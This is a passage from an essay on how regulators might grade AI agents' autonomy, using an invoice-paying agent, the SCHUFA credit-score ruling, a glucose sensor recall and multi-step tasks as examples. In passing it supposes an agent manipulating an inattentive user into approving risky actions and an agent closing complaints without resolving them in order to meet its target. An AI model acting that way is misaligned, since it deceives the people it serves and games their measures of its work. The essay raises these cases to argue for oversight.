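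Earned autonomy also needs a limit. Shajari describes a related framework, Earned Authority by Zhang and Zhang, in which the user sets a permanent limit on what the agent may do. Within that limit, the system can freely reduce the agent's authority but needs specified evidence to increase it. This asymmetry suits payments because restoring a check usually takes some of a clerk's time, while removing one too early could do much more harm.

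Companies treat new employees in a similar way, but the comparison can mislead. Shajari notes that an employer's trust also rests on professional duties, supervision and the employee's fear of losing their job or reputation, and software has no direct equivalent for most of these. Reed and colleagues add that an agent may confuse correlation with cause, or tolerate risks that its user would not. As with the FDA's proposed competency tests, a good record on ordinary cases is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a person.

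The record also comes from when the gate was in place, and fraudsters may behave differently once they learn that nobody looks at small payments. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that an agent with goals contrary to its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. That risk is another reason to base promotion on reconciled payments and planted errors instead of the number of approvals.

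### When the model or the task changes

Suppose the agent has qualified to pay up to $500 without approval, and the developer then replaces its model. Shajari distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. The test results for the old version are still accurate, but they may not apply to the new one. They may also stop applying when only the agent's surroundings change, for example if the company starts buying from a country whose invoices the agent has never processed.

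Other frameworks also provide for reassessment when an agent or its setting changes. An autonomy certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after a change, though a minor update could get a faster review. Liu and colleagues call for a new assessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change.

But starting again each time could make earned autonomy useless. The invoice agent needs three months to reach 3,000 payments. If its developer released a new model every three months, the agent would never get past asking for approval. The company would then have to give up the autonomy, refuse the updates (including security fixes) or find a quicker test.

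Shajari offers three responses that a company can combine when an agent changes. The company can withdraw the agent's authority until new evidence arrives, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep everything if the earlier tests explicitly covered that kind of change. If the invoice agent switched to a new model, for example, it might go on reading and drafting while a clerk again handled all its payments.

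Replaying old work would shorten the wait. The company has 3,000 past invoices with known correct payments, so it can run the new version on them all overnight, several times each because a language model's answers vary. DEKA used a similar method when it compared its insulin controller with Tidepool's on simulated days. A replay can quickly restore confidence in routine accuracy, but it can't show how the new version will handle a fraud that isn't in the old invoices. The company could therefore restore the $500 limit after a successful replay and new attack tests, but set a lower daily total for the first month.

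An agent can also change without a new model. It may learn a new procedure, gain a new tool or rewrite its own notes, as DiabAgent did when it updated its notes about each simulated patient. A company that reassesses its agent only when the model's version number changes will miss these updates. It also can't reassess the agent after every new note, so it has to decide in advance which changes matter. A note that a supplier's invoices never need checking should trigger a review, but one that records the supplier's preference for email is harmless.

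Little evidence exists so far about how well earned autonomy works in practice. Shajari, who has patent applications pending in this area, tested how an agent loses and recovers authority in a simulated trading system. The tests did not cover gradual expansion of authority, the part companies most want.

Giving an agent a new task is a bigger change than giving it a new model. An agent that has paid invoices well for a year should still start by drafting refunds rather than issuing them. Both tasks involve sending money, but refunds go to customers instead of known suppliers, often without a purchase order to check against, and the company may not be able to get the money back.

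## Where the line between advice and action fails

A grade based on the human step treats a system as less risky if a person takes the final action. This can be wrong, because some advice is dangerous and some automatic actions are harmless. The grade can also mislead when one approval covers many actions.

### A credit score that decides the loan

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a rough account of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers make the actual decisions.

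If SCHUFA was right, the score was only advice, and Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation might seem not to apply. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, but an employee of the lender who reads the score and signs the refusal adds a human step.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, rejected this view. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. The EU court held that a score with such a determining role is itself an automated decision. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as a law that authorises scoring or the person's explicit consent.

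The court's main worry was that companies could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting the work. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Reed and colleagues cite the general point that an organisation can fairly be held responsible for a risk only if it both knows about the risk and controls it. Neither company met both conditions here, since SCHUFA had the knowledge but the lender had the control.

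A defender of the human step can reply that it should count only if the person might realistically decide otherwise. That test is reasonable but hard to apply. A lender that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores may be following the score, or its staff may have noticed the same unpaid debts themselves. The lender could find out by having staff judge the same 100 applications with and without the score, but an applicant couldn't. If staff refused 95 with the score and 40 without it, the score would account for at least 55 refusals.

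German courts disagreed about what applicants had to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that a regional court in Bayreuth presumed the SCHUFA score was decisive and awarded €3,000 in damages, while higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg required specific proof in each case. In November 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA had to explain which factors and weights had produced one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

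On 21 October 2026, Germany's top civil court made it easier for applicants to prove that their score was decisive. Hesse (2026) explains in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that the court will generally presume this if applicants show only that a company received their score and made an unfavourable decision at about the same time. The court also sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, so SCHUFA doesn't yet have to tell those claimants more.

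In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but criticises the court for giving people a fuller explanation only after a score has kept them from getting something, such as a loan or a flat. The criticism is fair, because someone who learns of a mistake in their score after a landlord has chosen another tenant can't get the flat by correcting it.

### A sensor that only shows a number

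The recall of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors shows that information alone can be dangerous. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* places the recall in the most serious category. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with falsely low readings, though the sensors may not have caused all of them.

The FDA warns that people who trust such readings may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay their insulin. For the person in the first section, one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL. Suppose their glucose is 180 but the sensor shows 60. They eat 20 grams of sugar to treat a low they don't have, which raises their glucose by about 90, to 270. If the sensor still reads low at the next meal, they may skip their insulin for that meal. One such mistake is usually harmless, but going too long without enough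 insulin can lead to ketoacidosis.

In this example, a person makes every decision. That may not be true of every case in the recall, because some of the sensors were connected to insulin delivery devices and the FDA doesn't say how many of the injured people used one. But the harm can happen without such a device. A grade based on the human step would give the sensor the lowest autonomy rating, since it doesn't even recommend a dose.

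The grade is wrong here because the person usually has no second measurement to check the number against, as in the earlier example of a falsely high reading, so even a careful user can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong result.

But the recall doesn't show that removing the person would have been safer. A closed loop with the same sensor would have withheld insulin too. A person can also notice that they feel thirsty and unwell, and prick a finger. Some evidently did notice, because Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* reports that the company learned of the problem from users who got falsely low readings.

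The best remedy is to judge information by what people will do with it. A falsely low glucose reading leads to too little insulin, and a falsely high one can lead to an overdose. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* describes an earlier fault in some Libre 3 sensors that caused falsely high readings and could have led to severe low blood sugar. US regulators already judge sensors this way in part, since the class II rule sets binding accuracy limits for them even though a sensor never delivers insulin.

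### Harmless actions and dangerous advice

An AI agent that saves its changes to a company's code acts without a person. But the system that stores the code keeps the old versions, so a programmer can restore them. Zheng and colleagues treat such a change as reversible, unlike a command to an industrial chemical process.

Now compare the coding agent with an assistant that only advises a chemical plant's operator which valve to open. Suppose 5% of the agent's changes are bad and each takes 20 minutes to undo. The average cost is one minute of work per change. Suppose the assistant is wrong once in 10,000 times, the operator catches half of its errors, and an uncaught error causes $100 million of damage. The average cost is then:

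0.0001 × 0.5 × $100 million = $5,000 per recommendation

These numbers are invented, but the conclusion that the assistant deserves more scrutiny doesn't depend on them. Grading by the human step ranks the two in the opposite order.

For the same valve, a machine that advises is usually safer than one that opens the valve itself, provided the operator has time to think. The human step is therefore a sound safeguard, and one could object that it was never meant to compare different jobs. But a regulator has to put valves, loans and software in the same set of tiers, so the human step can't be the only basis for a tier.

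The coding agent can also cause harm. Some companies automatically release each change to their customers, and restoring the old code won't recover data that the new code has deleted. Zheng and colleagues therefore warn that reversibility depends heavily on the application.

### One approval for 200 actions

Suppose a user reads and approves an agent's one-page plan to update a year of supplier records, and the agent carries it out in 200 actions. The task has a human step, but the user has read none of the individual edits and emails.

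If each action is right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

To reduce this to 1%, the agent could make only about one error in 20,000 actions, an accuracy of 99.995%. So an error rate that seems excellent for a single action can be too high for a long task.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the result changes a lot without it. The table keeps the 0.1% error rate as the starting point.

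| How errors arise | Chance of at least one lasting error | Average number of lasting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 18% | 0.2 |
| From one shared cause that spoils all 200 actions or none | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Independently at first, but after one error each later action is wrong half the time | 18% | 9.5 |
| Independently, and someone undoes 90% of them in time | 2% | 0.02 |

When errors share a cause, such as a misread date format, they are much less likely to occur at all, but when they do, every record is wrong. This is better if a single leaked file would ruin the company, because errors happen less often. It is worse if the company can tolerate a few mistakes but not 200. Shared errors are also easier to find. A clerk who checks ten of the 200 records at random has only a 5% chance of finding a single bad one, but will certainly find the fault if all 200 are bad.

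The third row is probably the most worrying for agents, because later actions often depend on earlier ones. An agent that confuses two suppliers with similar names may go on to update the wrong address and email the wrong person. In the example, a run that goes wrong contains about 52 errors on average. A company that tests the agent on one action at a time would measure the 0.1% but miss the errors that follow from earlier ones.

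Undoing errors helps only if someone notices them in time. If 95% of errors could be undone but people noticed only 60% of those, the company would fix 57% of all errors and still have about an 8% chance of a lasting error. Fixing an early mistake may also mean repeating everything the agent did after it.

A company can therefore use one approval for all the reversible actions and separate approvals for the rest. If only five of the 200 actions are irreversible, the chance of at least one error among them is about 0.5%. If people caught 60% of these errors, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment with individual approvals, the chance of one getting through would fall to about 0.2%. The company still has to watch for steps that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination, like the copied invoice rows in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

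### Why insulin is an easy case

A closed-loop insulin system also takes many actions with little approval. It makes 288 adjustments a day, so at 99.9% reliability it would have a 25% chance of making at least one wrong adjustment on any given day. This is tolerable because each adjustment is small, and five minutes later the controller gets a new reading and can compensate.

Most AI agents lack these advantages. A general agent may write a contract and then delete files, so, unlike with insulin, there is no single quantity to limit. A daily spending cap would not stop it from attaching a confidential document to the wrong email.

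The feedback is also worse, because few agents have a target as easy to measure as glucose. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce customer complaints and measures its success by the number of open complaints. The agent could reach the target by closing complaints without resolving them. Glucose is unusual even in medicine. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a medical agent never observes the patient's condition directly and has to infer it from incomplete evidence such as images and earlier reports.

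General agents also have no equivalent of the insulin simulator that the FDA accepted. A simulated office would be harder to build because it would have to include other people, some of them dishonest. Developers replace their models often. Reed and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can drift during use even without a new version, because the agent keeps adapting to the information it receives.

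Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*, argue that regulators must move beyond "static device paradigms" and adopt adaptive oversight and flexible routes to approval. Their institute, EKFZ for Digital Health, describes a growing mismatch between autonomous agents and US and European device rules in *Researchers present regulatory solutions for safe implementation of AI in medicine*. Device rules work best when a manufacturer can state what its product is for and then test it. Both are harder to do for an agent that chooses its own steps and tools.

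Quantum Zeitgeist's news summary *AI Agents* lists several of the researchers' proposals. Regulators could use enforcement discretion more widely. In the long term, they could treat agents more like medical professionals, who complete structured training and gain autonomy only after showing that they can work safely. The researchers doubt that regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, could handle widespread use, because the sandboxes take too many resources.

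Enforcement discretion would get agents to patients sooner, but it wouldn't provide the missing evidence. The comparison with professionals is more promising because it makes autonomy depend on performance, although an agent's good record is weaker evidence than a doctor's.

The comparison with insulin devices is still useful for deliberately narrow agents, such as the invoice agent with its payment limits and regular reconciliation. If its owner also lets it negotiate contracts, most of the similarities disappear. The lessons from insulin devices therefore apply to particular uses of an agent, and a developer can't apply them to a general model.

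### The same mistake in thousands of companies

Clerks at different companies usually don't misread the same invoice. But if 10,000 companies use the same invoice agent, a forged invoice that gets past one copy may get past them all. With the daily limit of $8,000 from the earlier example, the companies could lose $80 million in a day even though each company's limit worked as intended.

The sensor recall had the same pattern. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that the fault affected about 3 million sensors. None of the seven deaths occurred in the United States, but about 60 of the injuries did. A user who looked only at their own sensor could not have known whether it was a single bad unit or part of a much larger problem.

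A grade based on one user at a time underestimates the possible harm from widely used systems. The estimate of harm should account for the number of users, whether the system gives advice or acts.

But critics of the human step tend to overlook that it can help stop a widespread attack even if most clerks miss it. A clerk who catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, the rate in Anthropic's coding experiment, protects one company poorly. If 10,000 such clerks see the same forged invoice, about 1,360 will refuse it. Even if only 100 companies keep their clerks, about 14 will. If these clerks can report the invoice to the developer, the developer can block the attack everywhere.

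This assumes that the clerks judge independently, but an unusually convincing forgery might get past nearly all of them. The benefit also depends on a shared channel for reports. Without one, 1,360 people would each see one odd invoice and take no further action.

### Four other ways to grade

If the human step can be a misleading measure, a regulator could instead grade systems by how much harm a plausible error could do (severity), whether someone can undo it (reversibility), how many kinds of data and action the system can reach (breadth of permissions), and how long an error is likely to go unnoticed (detection time). The entries in this table are judgements, and a different assessor might change some of them.

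| Case | Human step | Severity | Reversible | Breadth | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score that lenders follow | Yes | Serious | Partly | None, it only informs | Often until after a refusal |
| Faulty sensor, person doses | Yes | Can be fatal | No | None, it only informs | Hours or days without a second test |
| Insulin closed loop, good sensor | No, for background insulin | Can be fatal | No, but it can adjust the next dose | One drug | Often minutes |
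| Agent that saves code changes | No | Usually small | Yes, before release | One set of code | Minutes to days |
| Chemical plant command after approval | Yes | Can be fatal | No | One process | Seconds, perhaps too late |
| 200 actions after one approval | Once | Depends on the worst action | Partly | Wide | Often after the task |

Grading by **severity** gives sensible results for the sensor and the plant, which are underrated when graded by the human step, and for the code changes, which are overrated. But it doesn't account for safeguards, so a careful closed loop and a reckless one get the same grade because both deliver a drug that can kill. A determined assessor can also imagine a disaster for almost any system, so severity has to mean plausible harm.

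Reversibility distinguishes the code from the chemical plant and identifies which of the 200 actions need their own gate. But even an error that can be undone in principle may do lasting harm. A lender can reconsider a refused mortgage, but by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy.

Breadth of permissions is the easiest of the four variables to check, since a company can list the tools and data its agent can reach. It correctly flags the long task but fails badly on advice, because neither the credit score nor the sensor has permission to do anything. In those two cases, it is the worst of the four substitutes for the human step, since it leads to the same mistake.

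Detection time reveals the danger of the sensor, which can mislead its user for days. By itself it is misleading for the chemical plant, where operators may notice an explosion immediately. What matters is whether people can respond before the harm becomes permanent:

time to notice + time to undo < time until lasting harm

A company that releases new code once a week has plenty of time to undo a bad change that fails a check within an hour and takes a minute to reverse. A company that checks its accounts daily doesn't have enough time to recover a payment if a fraudster empties the receiving account in three hours. This test combines reversibility with detection time and works better than either alone, and an error that nobody can undo always fails it.

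### What the human step still does well

In several cases these variables are more accurate than the human step, but they are harder to establish. An outsider can check whether the invoice agent waits for approval but has no similar test for how severe a future error will be. Two honest assessors could disagree about severity, and a company's own assessor has a reason to choose the lower figure.

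Zheng and colleagues want definitions of autonomy that lead different reviewers to the same conclusion. They also want the definitions to last, so they recommend basing them on observable behaviour and on who has authority to decide. The human step meets both requirements better than severity or detection time does.

It is also easy to write into law. Article 22 applies to solely automated decisions and gives people a right to human intervention in many of the cases where such decisions are allowed. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise between EU member states left out a proposal to weaken the article. Reed and colleagues note that when AI only analyses and presents information, existing rules still hold the people who use it responsible. Firms must then use training and procedures to prevent rubber-stamping.

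The SCHUFA case shows that a more accurate rule can be harder to apply. The EU court replaced the simple question of who makes the final decision with the better question of whether the score determines it. Germany's top civil court didn't settle how applicants could prove this until October 2026, nearly three years later. It went back to facts that anyone can observe, namely that a company received the score and then refused the applicant.

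The human step can also be easy to verify but do little good. The bystander's button on a semi-automatic defibrillator is easy to find, and an auditor can confirm that a clerk clicked "approve" 400 times in a day, but neither fact shows that the bystander or the clerk could have caught an error. An audit that checks only whether the step exists would miss most of the problems described here.

### A combination that handles the cases better

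It is probably best to set the tier by severity and whether people can recover in time, then use the human step to decide what evidence the maker must provide. Severity should include how many users the same error could affect at once. Breadth determines how many separate assessments an agent needs, since the answer can differ for each kind of action.

The glucose sensor would then be in a high tier, because a lasting error can kill and users may not notice it in time. Since a person still decides the dose, the maker would have to show that the readings are accurate and that users know when to do a second test. A closed loop would also be in a high tier, but no person approves each dose, so its maker would have to provide limits, alarms and a tested fallback instead.

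An agent that saves code changes without approval could be in a low tier if the company tests each change before release. The chemical plant's agent would be in the highest tier even if an operator approved every command. The approval could justify lighter technical safeguards only if tests with planted errors showed that operators catch enough of them. For the 200-action task, the company would apply the test separately to the irreversible actions and put a gate before each one.

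The credit score is the hardest case. A wrong refusal is rarely fatal, but it can make someone lose a home, and often nobody finds the error in time. That would put the score in at least a middle tier. A lender could reduce SCHUFA's share of the burden by showing that its staff regularly decide against the score when they have other evidence. If it couldn't show this, the regulator would treat the score as the decision, as the EU court did.

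This combination requires more judgement than the human step alone, so companies would have more room to argue for a lower tier or to design a product around the boundary. A regulator could limit this by assuming that an error is irreversible until the company has demonstrated a recovery. For the invoice agent, the company could deliberately overpay a cooperating supplier without telling its own accounts staff, then measure how long they took to notice and get the money back.
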